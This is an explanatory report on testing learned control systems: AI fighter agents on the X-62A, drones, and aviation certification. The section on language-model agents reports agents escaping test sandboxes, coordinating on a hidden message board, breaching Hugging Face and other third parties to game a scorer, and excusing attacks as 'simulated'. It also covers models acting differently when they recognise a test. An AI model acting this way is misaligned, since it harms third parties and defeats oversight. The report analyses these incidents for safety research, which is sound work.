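### Dogfights in the X-62A

The best-documented X-62A flights belonged to Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Shield AI, one of the programme's contractors, describes its method in *Autonomy for the World*. The company's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before live flight, an agent was expected to shoot down its opponent in more than 90 per cent of offensive fights and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones. It then ran on real aircraft hardware before flying under supervision.

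*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in early simulations, but that those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would break a real jet. Engineers added the rules before the live flights, so the earlier victories are weak evidence of how well the agents would fight in a real aircraft.

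Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights in December 2022, all against simulated opponents and with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme saved a year or more by skipping a planned stage with smaller aircraft. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which the announcement does not describe.

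Shield AI reports that test pilots found its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed based on the distance to the other aircraft, and engineers added that limit to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

The X-62A made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, when it first fought a real F-16 with a human pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024). The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights.

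The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights are poor evidence of any one version's reliability. Even if one unchanged agent had made all 21 flights without a serious failure, its true failure rate could have been as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that officials withheld the wins and losses for national security reasons. DARPA claimed in a video that the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight, while Shield AI describes "near-zero safety violations" as a priority. The statements are compatible, but neither comes with a published count of violations.

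### When a trusted controller takes over

The X-62A's safety pilots were backed by an automatic system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The test software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan, which works on the aircraft. An older briefing, USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, gives limits of +6.8 and −2.44 times the force of gravity, slightly tighter than those of an ordinary F-16. The rules for stopping a dogfight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum distance of 1,000 feet between aircraft.

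In the general method, which engineers call run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller and lets a simpler, trusted one take over before the aircraft crosses a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. The monitor would check the positions of both aircraft and the network's commands, and step in to prevent a collision or keep the wingman inside the test area. A safety pilot and safety trips would provide further protection.

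The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose an aircraft is diving at speed v and angle θ towards an altitude floor. The backup controller needs t seconds to take over, then pulls out along a circular arc at constant speed, with acceleration a towards the centre of the arc. The aircraft loses a height of

vt sin θ + (v²/a)(1 − cos θ).

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second and, after a 1-second delay, pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It loses 234 metres of height before levelling out from a 30-degree dive, and 673 metres from a 60-degree dive. A monitor with one fixed warning height would either interrupt gentle dives needlessly or react too late to steep ones.

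The calculation also depends on a model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft can pull out with only half the assumed acceleration, it loses 368 metres of altitude recovering from the 30-degree dive and ends up 134 metres below the floor. The backup controller therefore needs its own validation against flight data, though a pull-out is much easier to test than a whole dogfight.

Run-time assurance also requires a limit that the aircraft can measure. Altitude is easy to measure, but a monitor can protect the tail fin only if it can sense the load on the fin or estimate it with a reliable model. A monitor that shares a faulty sensor with the controller may fail when the controller does, as DART's collision avoidance software did. Some mistakes, such as following the wrong aircraft at a safe distance, may not cross any physical limit.

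The F-16 gives good reason to think that a backup controller can work in aircraft. It already has a system that takes control to avoid an impending crash if the pilot does not react, and James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that it had saved a number of lives. But a successful rescue is evidence only for the backup controller, so outsiders judging a learned policy need to know how often the backup or the safety pilot took over.

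### Ordinary fighters and real sensors

The X-62A's early agents also had an advantage over human pilots. Valpiani later told Aerospace America that the agents had worked with "perfect" information and simulations instead of live sensors. A policy tested this way may still fail when a radar loses its target. Ariane 5's tests similarly missed a fault inside a real sensor.

DARPA and the Air Force have since modified several ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. The changes include an automatic throttle, which King describes in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

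AFMC's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes how the team tested the modified aircraft before testing an agent in it. After ground tests and simulation going back to 2024, the team flew the aircraft in June 2026 to check that it worked safely. In July, a pilot took off, handed control to an agent and took control back to land. The agents had trained through thousands of hours of simulation. They are due to move on from basic flying to dogfights, then to one-against-one fights at longer range, and eventually to four-against-four fights.

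This order makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, because each stage adds only a few new difficulties. The July flight shows only that the hand-over and some agent-controlled flying worked. DARPA's announcement includes no measurements of how well the agent flew, and in it Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

The X-62A has also begun to use a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) identifies the target as a T-38 jet and the sensor as an infrared pod, and reports that integration and ground testing took three months. Relying on a real sensor makes the test harder than having perfect information, but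 the results are the company's own, and a success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts.

Another X-62A project, Have Remy, tested agents that evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points and says the company's engineers could recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation, then test corrections within hours. The students who flew the tests also gave feedback on algorithms for measuring how closely flight matched simulation, according to Defence Industry Europe. Those measurements would be better evidence of transfer than the number of test points.

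The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter. According to the company's account in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026), the agents gathered millions of simulated flight hours, then controlled the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range. Saab says it built safety into the development process from the start. The article does not give the number of flights, the safeguards in the air or any differences from simulation, so it supports little more than the claim that the flights took place.

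### Racing drones

Drone racing provides better measurements, partly because a crash damages only a drone. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on a simple physical model, then tested it on a more realistic model and on a real drone in an indoor arena. They compared it with two conventional controllers designed with the same simple model. One followed a precomputed fastest path, and the other kept replanning to balance speed against staying near a path.

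| Completed runs | Fixed fastest path | Continuous replanning | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| More realistic model | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The learned policy transferred without further training, and its average lap time rose only from 5.14 seconds in the simple model to 5.35 in reality. But it failed in 15 per cent of real runs, although it had completed all 50 runs in each simulator. Fifty runs without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above about 6 per cent, so even the more realistic model probably made the task too easy. Song and colleagues say the difficulties of real flight include changing delays and large drops in battery voltage.

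The reward helped to make the policy robust. When Song and colleagues trained a policy to follow the fixed path, it failed on the more realistic model, as the conventional controller had. A policy rewarded for progress through the gates succeeded, even without training on varied simulators. It kept further from the gates' edges, which left it room to recover when the drone did not respond as expected.

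The comparison is somewhat unfair to the conventional controllers, which people can tune to fly more cautiously. When researchers limited the path-following controller's thrust in earlier work, it completed every real run, with an average lap of 6.12 seconds. The learned policy was faster, but an operator who cared more about avoiding crashes might prefer the slower controller.

### A simulator that made turning twice as hard

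*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) reports the most detailed of these flight tests, which used a propeller drone with a wingspan of 1.7 metres, trained to intercept other drones. Its policy used filtered camera data to control the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder directly. The researchers based their simulator on measurements from three flights. It matched the real aircraft only roughly, so they varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent during training and added wind, camera errors and periods when the target disappeared.

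The researchers first tested the policy against a stationary target that the computer drew into the camera's view, which let them test the flying separately from the detection of real aircraft. The policy hit this virtual target in five of six attempts, then came within 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight. The researchers counted three interceptions in six attempts against a real drone whose pilot was trying to evade it.

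In the tests against a real target, pilots on the ground aimed the interceptor, switched on the policy and took back control before the aircraft could collide. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the researchers used video images to estimate distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres. The aircraft probably came closer after the last two images, but these tests were less clearly successful than the virtual interceptions, which had a 3-metre limit.

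The flights differed from training in several ways. In early tests, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50. In one attempt, it chased what was probably a bird or another aircraft, because the simulator had never included false targets. Training episodes had also ended at interception, so in flight, after passing a virtual target, the policy turned sharply to find it again.

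After the flights, the researchers found a much larger error in the simulator, which had mixed two reference frames. Velocity measured relative to the ground changes according to

dv/dt = F/m,

where F is the total force and m the mass. Velocity measured along the aircraft's own axes needs an extra term, because those axes turn with the aircraft:

dv/dt = F/m − ω × v,

where ω is the rate of turn. The simulator tracked velocity relative to the ground but included the extra term anyway. A steady turn needs an acceleration of ω × v, so the simulated aircraft needed a force of 2m(ω × v), twice the correct amount. At 25 metres per second and 0.4 radians per second, for example, the wings would have to provide 20 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration instead of 10.

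The policy flew successfully despite this error, and its score fell only slightly when the researchers corrected the simulator. A learning agent therefore does not always exploit a simulator's errors. This error made the simulated aircraft harder to turn than the real one, so the agent could not use it to raise its score. The policy could also correct its commands up to 50 times a second in flight. If the simulator had instead made turning twice as easy, the policy might have learned to start its turns too late.

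The case is still weak evidence that simulator errors are usually harmless. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 policies and reported only the one that succeeded in flight. They did not fly a policy trained in the corrected simulator, so nobody knows how much the error reduced performance. Three successes in six attempts against a real target are also consistent with a true success rate from about 12 to 88 per cent.

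The policy also swung the rudder from side to side in simulation and in flight, with larger movements when it estimated that the target was further away. It may have exploited the simulator, which treated the aircraft as a rigid body and so left out any strain on the tail, although the small drone survived the swinging. The researchers considered whether the swinging helped the policy to judge distance, find a lost target or slow down, and whether the turning error had caused it, but their tests supported none of these explanations. Replacing the policy's rudder commands with an ordinary damper made little difference to its success in simulation.

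## AI agents that recognised or left their test environments

Developers testing language-model agents cannot take for granted two things that people usually assume about flight simulators: that a crash does no damage outside the simulator, and that a pilot's performance in it is a fair guide to the same pilot's performance in the air. The agents run on real computers, so only the barriers around those computers keep a harmful action inside the test. The agents can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may act differently because of it.

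### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into software and retrieve a secret answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, and they found ways to use it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

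In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application at another cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

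METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their investigation did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, so OpenAI's account of it has no such independent check.

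Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. They gained nothing by this, because they already had answers the scorer would have accepted.

The episodic reset also failed to give each run a clean start, because agents that started days later could read what earlier ones had written on the message board. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who handled an outage of the shared service in July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed once engineers had rebuilt the service.

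OpenAI has since isolated its test computers more tightly and restricted their internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop when a task is broken.

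OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different incident.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

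Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems then ran. An unreleased research model got into a third company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

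According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked its partners to check the test environment's isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved. Prompts should now include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

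In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real software project. Better isolation would not have prevented this, because the access was deliberate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test.

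### Whether the models took the targets for a simulation

In July, Anthropic explained the three incidents mostly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers later showed Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its own run, without the surrounding context. The model was much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than it had been during the incident. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, but this hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The talk of a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than the cause of the attack, though starting a replay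 partway through an attack may itself encourage the model to continue.

Training may have contributed, since many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, this is a form of negative training, because a habit that was harmless in simulation became dangerous outside it. But the evidence is incomplete. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the setting was simulated, and this became less common as training went on.

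The excuse also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

### From an incident to a rate

An incident report can show that a failure is possible, but it seldom shows how often the failure happens. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate may be higher when an open connection is combined with a task that the model cannot solve as intended, because most of the runs probably did not have both.

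Anthropic later recreated that combination in simulation, using an automated auditor that tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Nobody knows how often users create such conditions, so these figures are not deployment rates either. They are better evidence of how the models differ, although Anthropic warns that even the ranking depends on details of the auditor.

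OpenAI's incident is even harder to convert into a rate. About 58 per cent of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were reading one another's messages, so they were not 1,200 independent trials. A few persuasive messages might have recruited hundreds of agents. OpenAI also found that attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer when it tested a model with the instructions and software that its customers use. The July agents ran without these, so their test resembled a simulator set up for the wrong version of an aircraft.

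METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations, but such a scan can easily miss a case, as Anthropic's first search did.

Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of behaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Like the people who write failure scripts for pilots, its auditors could test only the situations they had thought of.

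### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. Researchers look for it in three main ways.

One way to test whether models can recognise tests is to show them transcripts and ask which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with transcripts from tests and from real use, using questions calibrated for each judge model. Earlier work had found that leading models do much better than chance. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not have been thinking about whether it was being tested while doing the task.

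Researchers can also examine the model's written reasoning, usually by having a second model judge it. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the judge scores each transcript, and a score of 4 or more counts as awareness. Under its instructions, the word "test" is not always sufficient evidence. This is sensible because a programming agent may write the word often without suspecting that it is being tested.

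Many models rarely state that they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5 per cent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. The model may have recognised more tests, or it may have mentioned them more often.

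In the third method, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this worked in all six open models it examined, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. However, the probe may be picking up differences in style that the model never uses.

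### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters to the result only if the model then acts differently. Let a be the share of runs in which the model takes its situation for a test, h₁ the rate of harmful actions in those runs, and h₀ the rate in the others. The overall rate is

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀.

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate is 8.4 per cent, close to the true rate of 10 per cent in ordinary use. If it recognises nine-tenths, the measured rate falls to 2.8 per cent. If the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it recognises a test, recognition does not affect the measured rate.

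Experiments have given different results on how much thoughts about being tested change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. In other experiments, on open models, the same kind of edit had at most a small effect on the answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as three separate things.

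The usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test, which would make them look safer than they are. The Claude incidents show that models can also behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated replication, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had described something about the situation as fake. The situation was in fact simulated, so the test may exaggerate how badly they would behave when they know that a system is real. But a model can also behave this way on a real system if it mistakes that system for a test.

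Developers with access to a model's internals may be able to correct for its recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack that access, and the paper mentions one that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

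### Pilots on checks and on ordinary flights

A pilot always knows when he is in a simulator, so an examiner can allow for this in every result. An AI agent may or may not recognise a test, so its developer has to guess which runs were affected. Even so, a pilot may behave differently in a simulator check than on a routine flight. During the check, he expects something to fail and has every reason to follow each procedure exactly. At the end of a long working day, he may skip a callout or continue an approach that he should abandon. A passed check is therefore good evidence that he can follow procedures, but weaker evidence that he usually does.

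In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in an airline's cockpits on ordinary flights and record the problems crews meet, the errors they make and how they handle both. Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas began developing the method in 1994, when the airline wanted to know whether its teamwork training carried over to normal flying. The observers keep the crews' identities confidential and the airline does not punish the errors they record, which gives pilots less reason to act differently while being watched.

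Flight-data monitoring covers far more flights than examiners' checks do. A program reads the aircraft's recordings and flags values outside set limits, such as too high a speed close to the runway. Suppose 300 of an airline's 10,000 approaches were too fast and nearly all of those crews landed anyway. Monitoring would reveal this habit, but a check might never do so, because most crews would break off the same approach in front of an examiner.

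In the cockpit observations that ICAO used for evidence-based training, crews similarly continued nearly all unstable approaches to a landing. To measure the gap between checks and ordinary flights directly, an airline would need check results for the same crews. It would also have to allow for the observer's effect on pilots, who know they are being watched. Comparing recordings from flights with and without an observer could show the size of that effect, but identifying those flights might weaken the promise of confidentiality.

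Neither method provides much information about emergencies. A small airline may go years without recording an engine failure on take-off, so simulator sessions remain its main evidence of how a crew would cope.

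## What aviation authorities ask of learned systems

Airlines judge crews by simulator checks and recordings of ordinary flights. Regulators are starting to ask for a similar mix of testing and monitoring for software that learns its behaviour from data.

Existing software standards fit learned systems badly. They require engineers to trace each line of code to a written requirement. A neural network that finds runways in camera images may contain millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Tests that exercise every line of code also reveal little, because the program runs the same few loops of multiplication on every image. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) therefore outlined what a new standard would need.

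### What is binding and what is still a draft

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, with duties phased in |
| EASA AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Plan |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |
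| FAA Roadmap, Version I | July 2024 | Plan |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | In preparation | Draft industry standard |

EASA (2026) explained in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that the AI Act amends Europe's basic aviation law, and that the two must work together. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for doing this. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

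EASA can refer to Issue 02 of its concept paper in an individual certification project, so a manufacturer may have to address the paper's contents before any general rule exists. EASA (2026) took comments on the next issue until 12 August.

In the United States, the FAA's research advisers recommended work on AI assurance in 2022, and the agency began writing its AI safety roadmap in May 2023 (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned to tell applicants, in a policy statement due in late 2024, to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early.

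SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a shared standard. EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

### A runway detector from design to service

Issue 02 partly applies EASA's guidelines to several examples, including a visual landing guidance system studied with the company Daedalean. A simpler runway detector, with invented numbers, can illustrate the main steps. Its network receives images from a camera in the aircraft's nose and estimates where the runway's corners are. The aircraft then calculates its distance from the centreline.

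The developer first has to state what the detector is for. EASA sorts AI into levels according to the human role. A detector that only draws the runway's outline on the pilot's display would be Level 1, assistance. If it steered the aircraft under the pilot's oversight, it would be Level 2. Level 3 covers systems that work with little or no human intervention in real time. The possible harm matters too. A wrong outline in clear weather may be a nuisance, but the same error during automatic steering in fog could cause a crash.

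Developers next declare the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the network has to work. For the whole landing system, these might be paved runways, daylight and at least 5 kilometres' visibility. The list for the network is more detailed and includes the Sun's position in the image and dirt on the lens. Unlike a simulator's validity range, the ODD is set before the evidence is gathered, and developers must then show that the network works throughout it.

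Drawing up that list is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA's definitions come without further guidance for developers, and proposes a standard table for recording the conditions. Even a good table can hide combinations of conditions that the data doesn't cover. For example, six conditions with five bands each make 15,625 combinations. If 20,000 images were spread across these at random, about 28 per cent of the combinations would have no image.

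The training and test data must be correct, which here means that the runway corners are marked in the right places. They must also cover the ODD and resemble the conditions of actual service. Suppose the detector fails on 0.1 per cent of images in good light and 2 per cent with the Sun low ahead. If a tenth of the test images have a low Sun, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

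If the real figure is three-tenths, the rate in service will be 0.67 per cent, more than twice as high, even though the network has not changed. Reporting each condition separately would reveal this weakness.

Developers can fill some gaps with artificial images. Thales (2026), an aircraft electronics maker, treats generating data and training agents as separate uses of simulation for AI. But if the simulator draws every runway edge too sharply, the detector may learn to depend on sharp edges, so its final test needs real images.

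EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its approach to checking the data and the training process. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, explains that engineers must also check the trained model's implementation. For instance, a flight computer that stores numbers with fewer digits than the training computer could shift the estimated runway corners.

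### Testing on runways it has never seen

A detector generalises if it works on images it was not trained on. Splitting one collection of images at random is a poor way to test this. A camera taking ten images a second records 600 in a one-minute approach, and neighbouring images are almost identical. If some go into training and others into the test, the detector can score well by recognising an approach from its training data. Keeping whole runways out of the training data makes the test fairer.

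The same similarity can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a detector makes no serious errors in 100,000 images from 200 independent approaches. Treating every image as independent would put the failure rate below 0.003 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Counting approaches instead gives an upper limit of about 1.5 per cent per approach. The second calculation is safer, because a low Sun or a dirty lens would probably affect the whole approach. A limit of 1.5 per cent is far too high for a detector that steers alone in fog, so its designer would need much more evidence, an independent check on the aircraft's position, or a less critical role for the detector.

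Engineers also have to test robustness, for example whether a raindrop on the lens shifts the estimated runway position sideways. EASA's MLEAP research project examined practical methods for assessing generalisation, data and robustness. If engineers compare 50 networks on the same test images and choose the best, its score tends to overstate its performance (the optimiser's curse), so they need fresh images for the final result.

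After approval, operators have to watch for problems such as falling performance, unexpected behaviour and changes in the data. An ordinary landing has no marked runway corners to check the detector against, so an airline might compare its estimates with a precise satellite track afterwards. If the average disagreement grew from 1 metre to 3 over a winter, engineers could look for worn cameras or for snow that was missing from the training images. This monitoring is good at finding gradual changes, but it may come too late to prevent the first serious error.

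### Frozen networks and learning in service

If engineers freeze the detector before approval, its learned parameters stay fixed and every aircraft runs the same version. This suits existing certification, in which evidence applies to a specific version and engineers assess each change. A network that keeps learning in service changes its own parameters, so earlier test results may no longer apply to it.

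The problem grows with the size of the fleet. If 100 aircraft each updated their own detector once a week, they would produce 5,200 versions a year. A detector on northern routes might improve in snow and get worse in strong sunlight. Because the detectors would differ, a safe record on one aircraft would be weaker evidence about the others. A detector that learned from its own estimates could also reinforce its mistakes.

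Engineers can build a detector with fixed weights so that the same image always gives the same output. EUROCAE's working-group page describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", which is too broad for such a detector. Chance usually affects training, for example through the order of the images. Even if the detector is deterministic, its response to a new image may still be hard to predict.

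A frozen network keeps any known weakness until engineers release a new version. They can collect images in service, retrain the network on the ground and repeat the tests before installing it. This is slower than learning in flight, but someone can reject a bad update before it is used.

### Reinforcement learning and its simulator

Europe's rulemaking is at an earlier stage for reinforcement learning than for supervised and unsupervised learning. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* indicates that NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without them, but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Proposed Issue 03, which is draft guidance, includes reinforcement learning.

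The methods for a runway detector do not transfer directly to an agent that learns by trial and error. The detector's training images are fixed, so engineers can inspect them in advance, and a detector that only outlines the runway has little influence on the next image. A learning agent's actions determine which situations it meets, so each change in its policy changes its training data. Even if engineers approve a well-balanced set of starting conditions, the agent could spend most of its time in situations the simulator models badly.

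According to the mefby post, Proposed Issue 03 calls for correct, complete and representative training data or scenarios. For an agent, scenarios might specify the wind, the aircraft's weight and the moment an engine fails. Even well-chosen scenarios cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics.

Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor its September paper sets an accuracy standard for a simulator that trains an agent. The September paper treats AI-based tools much as DO-330 treats conventional ones, in that whether a tool needs qualification depends on whether somebody independently checks its output. It would be sensible to apply the same reasoning to a training simulator. A developer who tested the finished policy thoroughly using other evidence could accept a cruder simulator, while one who used the same simulator for training and approval would have to prove much more about it.

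Researchers have begun to propose more specific methods. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments for machine learning, to systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding with anything. The example helps show which claims a safety argument needs, but an aircraft can fail in many more ways, and no aviation authority is required to accept the method.

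### Pace and the pilot's role

Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA expects pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade, then fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA's roadmap gives no dates, but both agencies want to start with limited uses. The Air Current describes the FAA's approach as incremental and notes its emphasis on treating AI as a tool, not a human.

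EASA also states in its September paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough to make a system safe, and warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. A pilot who has seen the runway detector work 999 times may not look closely the next time. For Level 3, the mefby post suggests that instead of a person watching throughout, a remote person could step in when alerted, or an independent system could imitate the watching human, much as the X-62A's safety trips do. Remote help is limited close to the ground, because an airliner descending at 700 feet a minute reaches the runway about 17 seconds after an alert at 200 feet.

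Developers have promoted both learned systems and a continuing human role. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, argue that machine learning can help with problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. AVweb reports that Kairós Aeroespacial said "the pilot remains the decision-maker" when describing its AI system. The company can easily make that commitment because the system only advises crews by helping them compare options.

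The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits than EASA and regards "black box" systems as unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA asks for explanations suited to whoever needs them, so a pilot might see a warning that a detector is unreliable while an investigator gets technical records. They disagree over whether extensive testing within a declared operational design domain can make up for incomplete understanding of the network. It probably can for a detector with an independent check. The pilots' objection is stronger when the network controls the aircraft and nobody can recognise its mistake in time.

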